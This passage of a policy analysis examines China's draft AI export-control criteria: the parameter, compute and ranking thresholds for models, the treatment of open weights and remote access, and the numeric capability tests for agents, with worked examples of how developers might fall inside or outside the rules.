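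Only ERNIE 5.0 would clearly need a licence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a fifth below the size limit. Nanfengchuang places it in the global top ten but does not name the ranking.

It is harder to say which of the four meet the compute test. Most very large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's older V3 used about 5.5 per cent. If Kimi K3 uses the same share, it uses about 154 billion parameters per token, and Moonshot would have needed roughly 108 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^26 operations. That is about seven times what DeepSeek used for V3. Kimi K3 could therefore be well over the size limit and still under the compute limit.

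Conversely, a model with only 500 billion parameters can pass 10^26 operations if it uses every parameter for each token and trains on enough text.

### Parameter count as a trigger

Anyone with the model file can check its parameter count, which is one clear advantage of this test over the other two. The developer chooses the number before training, and an inspector can confirm it in minutes without knowing how the model was trained. Storing each parameter less precisely shrinks the file but doesn't change the count.

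A model's parameter count is a poor guide to its ability, though. Developers can give it more parameters without training it well, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is evidently competitive with larger models.

A developer could also avoid the limit by planning a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, much as Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under an American limit, or by shrinking a finished model. Large models that use few of their parameters at a time consist partly of separate blocks called experts, and the developer can remove the ones that contribute least. In 2025 researchers at Cerebras, an American chip company, removed half the experts from an earlier Kimi model with little loss on programming tasks. Baidu would need to remove just over a sixth of ERNIE 5.0's parameters to bring it below two trillion.

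The compute test might still cover the smaller model, since removing experts does not change how much compute was used in training. A cut-down version made for one foreign customer would have no ranking of its own, but the rank test might cover it if officials treated it as the same model as the original.

The size limit will also go out of date. At least three Chinese models already exceed it, and TMTPost reported in August that ByteDance was developing one with several trillion parameters. If models keep growing, two trillion parameters may soon be ordinary. The ministries say they will remove outdated technology from the catalogue, but they have to decide on each removal.

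### Published weights and remote services

The draft excludes technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. A foreign company that downloaded Kimi K3 in July can keep using it, and Moonshot needs no licence to let others download the same files.

A company publishing a restricted model for the first time would instead need an "automatic licence", according to Xie and Huang (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The ministry describes this licence as letting the export go ahead more or less as soon as the company reports it. If the next Kimi model met one of the three tests, its developer would therefore have to report it before releasing the weights. American export law has no such step for published material.

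The exemption also covers only what a developer has published. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, but it could still need a licence to sell a foreign company any of the model's training data, software or methods that it has kept secret.

For closed models, the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The spokesperson quoted by Xie and Huang said that using a model through a website, app or programming interface does not count as a transfer, and neither does running a lightweight version on a customer's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts, but a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence because the ministry considers the risk easier to control.

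Baidu would therefore not need a licence to let a bank in Jakarta use ERNIE 5.0 over the internet from servers in China. If Baidu put the model in its own data centre in Singapore to give the bank faster answers, it would need an automatic licence. If it installed the model on the bank's computers, it would need an ordinary licence.

This is almost the opposite of the American order in June, which treated remote use of two Anthropic models as an export. China's approach makes sense if the aim is to keep technology from leaving, because the bank never receives the weights and Baidu can cut off its access. It does much less to stop misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only the model's answers. A foreign developer can also use the model's answers to train a competing model.

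### Numerical tests for agents

The draft has separate criteria for AI agents. As Nanfengchuang describes them, an agent would come under control if it met the requirements in any one row of this table:

| Ability | Scale | Required results |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A chain of at least 20 subtasks | Divides up tasks with 80% accuracy and completes 90% of subtasks |
| Cooperation | At least 60 agents working at once | Takes no more than twice as long as a single agent, with 85% consistency |
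| Using tools | At least 200 outside tools | Picks the right tool 90% of the time and succeeds 90% of the time when combining three or more |

A second set of criteria covers agents that make fast decisions in changing situations. To be covered, an agent must either plan at least 20 steps ahead or run at least ten agents at once. It must also react within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, and beat 90 per cent of humans at a standard strategic game. Nanfengchuang says the criteria could cover the technology behind Chinese systems that play *StarCraft II* and the mobile game *Honor of Kings*, though not the games themselves.

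The draft would also ban companies from exporting agents that meet the same thresholds and are mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.

These are capability tests with published thresholds, which the American framework lacks. A developer can check its product against the thresholds before signing a contract, but the announcement does not name a laboratory to run the tests. The exporter would presumably test its own agent first, since it has to decide whether to apply for a licence, and it would benefit from a low score.

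The planning test shows how much the tester would have to decide. If every failure ends the job, an agent that completes 90 per cent of subtasks has only a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) of getting through 20 in a row. An agent with the same success rate per attempt might finish most jobs if it notices its mistakes and tries again. The threshold could therefore cover both a very unreliable agent and a very useful one.

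The result also depends on the tasks. Ninety per cent is easy to reach if the subtasks are as simple as finding a file or sending a message, and much harder if they are steps in breaking into a network. The tester also has to decide what counts as a subtask. "Book the trip" could be one subtask or five, and a developer could design its agent to work in 19 larger steps instead of 20 small ones. To score how accurately the agent divides up a task, the tester would need a reference answer, although there may be several good ways to do the task.

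To test cooperation, the tester would have to know whether the 60 agents do the same job as the single agent or 60 times as much work. If they do the same job, a group that takes almost twice as long as one agent would pass, though that is little evidence of dangerous ability. "Consistency" could mean that the agents agree with one another or the group gives the same result each time.

Some of the numbers are settings that a company can change. It could sell software that runs at most 59 agents, and a customer could start two groups of them. It could supply 199 tools and let the customer add more. The ministries could judge an agent by what a customer can easily make it do, as American officials did for chips with removable software locks.

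Nanfengchuang expects the criteria to affect office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if the companies move the technology abroad. That seems likely, because a business agent needs to plan, cooperate and use many tools to be worth buying. But meeting the criteria is very weak evidence of whether an agent can do harm.

### Which top ten?

The ranking test is the most unusual part of the draft. Officials would judge a model's position at the time of export by public rankings, usage or comparable measures.

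The top-ten test has the advantage of updating itself as the rankings change, so officials don't have to forecast anything. It can also cover a small, efficient model that falls below the fixed limits on both compute and size, as it apparently does with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Rank also gives a rough idea of foreign availability. If a Chinese model is in eleventh place, ten others rank higher, and some will probably come from other countries. But if most of those ten are closed American models, a foreign buyer can use them only over the internet, and the Chinese model may be the best one it can install on its own servers.

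The ranking test would cover any Chinese model in the top ten, even if all the leading models were harmless. If twenty models could bring down a power grid, it would not cover the ten ranked lowest. The number of models China controls would also depend on how well its companies are doing. The test would cover more models if seven of the top ten were Chinese than if two were, even if those two were more dangerous than any of the seven.

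Whether a model is in the top ten could depend on which ranking is used. Kimi K3 scored 1,679 in July on Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on building the visible parts of websites, according to Guancha's *从DeepSeek到K3* (2026). Of the three models the article compares, Claude Fable 5 was second with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol was third with 1,618. Kimi K3 was therefore first in the world at one kind of programming, but this is not evidence that it was in the top ten at mathematics or hacking.

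Separate rankings exist for translation, medicine, image recognition and many other skills. The draft will cover many specialised models if a top-ten place on any one ranking is enough, but almost none if a model has to be in the top ten on all of them. Officials will have to choose between these rules, and until they publish their choice, a developer can't be sure whether its model is covered.

Luck also affects which models near the cut-off make the top ten, because identical copies of a model can rank several places apart. Developers who have found ways to raise their models' rankings could probably also lower them.

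Private organisations, some of them American, run the rankings. Whether a Chinese developer needs a licence from Beijing could therefore depend on an American company's decision to list a model, retire an old one or count three versions of one model separately. Usage figures are also an unreliable guide to capability, because a cheap model built into a popular app might have more users than a much stronger one.

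### Timing an export

Suppose a Chinese company wants to install Plover, an invented closed model, on a foreign customer's servers. Plover has 1.8 trillion parameters and was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. Both figures are below the fixed limits, so only the ranking matters.

| Date | What has happened | Plover's rank | Licence under the ranking test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company has finished Plover but not released it | None | Probably not |
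| 1 March | The public can use Plover, and ranking sites have tested it | 8th | Yes |
| 1 May | Three better models have come out | 11th | No |
| 1 June | A ranking site has removed two older models above Plover | 9th | Yes |

Plover is the same model on all four dates. If it could break into a hospital's computers in March, it still can in May, though the company no longer needs a licence to export it.

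The company could avoid the test by transferring the weights in February, before anyone has ranked them. Officials might argue that "comparable measures" include the company's own test results, but they would need to see those results before the transfer.

It could also keep Plover off the rankings by selling it only to a few companies whose contracts forbid them to publish test results. The reference to usage would not help officials much, since a model with six large customers may have few users. A company that stays off the rankings gives up one of the cheapest ways to find customers, but this matters little if it already has a buyer.

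The company could also wait until May, or shorten the wait by releasing a better model. Plover would then fall one place, or perhaps three if the ranking site listed three versions of the new model. The company could offer the new model over the internet, which needs no licence, and export Plover's weights. This would make business sense even without the rule, since companies often sell older technology more freely than their newest.

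None of these tactics would work if Plover had 2.1 trillion parameters or had taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, because it would then need a licence on every date in the table, whatever its rank. The fixed tests are therefore most useful against developers of very large models, who can't easily hide or change what they have built. Developers of efficient models have more ways to avoid needing a licence, and the ranking test is the only one of the three that might cover them.

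Because meeting any one test is enough to require a licence, a model over a fixed limit stays controlled however far it falls in the rankings. ERNIE 5.0 would still need a licence because of its size even if it dropped to fiftieth place. The ranking test can therefore only add strong models that the fixed limits miss. The Diffusion Rule at least tried to release weaker models, by raising its compute limit as open models improved.

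Officials could reduce the timing problem by using a model's best rank over the previous year instead of its rank on the day of export. Under that rule, Plover would have needed a licence in May. Officials could also require developers to submit unreleased models for testing, but China would then have to run the kind of government tests that a ranking was supposed to replace.

### Security, advantage and open weights

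The ministry says its first aim is to keep AI "safe and controllable". Its main example is technology that uses AI to write and disguise malicious code, which attackers could use against infrastructure, defence companies or government networks. The draft would prohibit exports of that technology and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. These entries concern a particular use, so they fit the security argument much better than a general ranking does.

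A top-ten test suits keeping a technological lead better than preventing attacks. According to CCTV News, the spokesperson promised to remove technology from the list if it is "not advanced" or outdated. That rule makes sense for protecting a lead but not for preventing attacks, because an old tool can still do damage. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese analysts mention both national security and the need to stop "the outflow of core technologies". They also say the list will not impede international exchange, because companies can still export restricted technology if they follow the rules.

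The ministry describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. It also promises easier exports for Chinese companies that build their own data centres abroad or do joint research there, and more help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Nanfengchuang, however, says China has entered a phase of putting "technological sovereignty" first and that the list gives Beijing something to bargain with in international talks on AI.

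Outsiders disagree most about open weights. In July, OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reported, citing two people involved in the talks, that the commerce ministry had discussed limiting foreign downloads of model weights with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* says people in the industry reportedly warned officials about the effects of tighter controls, and notes that downloadable weights have helped Chinese models win users abroad.

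Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written before the draft came out, advised businesses to keep a backup supplier and to stop assuming that every new model from Alibaba, Zhipu or DeepSeek would appear worldwide at once with downloadable weights. It did not, however, expect Chinese open models to disappear.

The draft is milder than the July reports suggested because it would exempt published models and grant automatic licences for new releases. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) concludes that DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding abroad while Beijing gained more oversight. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) places more emphasis on the restrictions, which it says could become more clearly defined for Chinese companies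 going overseas.

The more optimistic reading is probably right for now. The Chinese government has praised open models as a national achievement, and the draft would make them easier to export than closed ones. A developer like Baidu might find it simpler to publish a restricted model than to license it to one foreign bank.

Gradient Flow's advice is still sound, because an automatic licence leaves the ministry some control over releases. Once the developer of a top-ten model has to report a release in advance, officials have a chance to object. They could also later replace the automatic licence with an ordinary one without changing any of the three tests. A foreign business that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep its copy, but it can't count on getting the next version.
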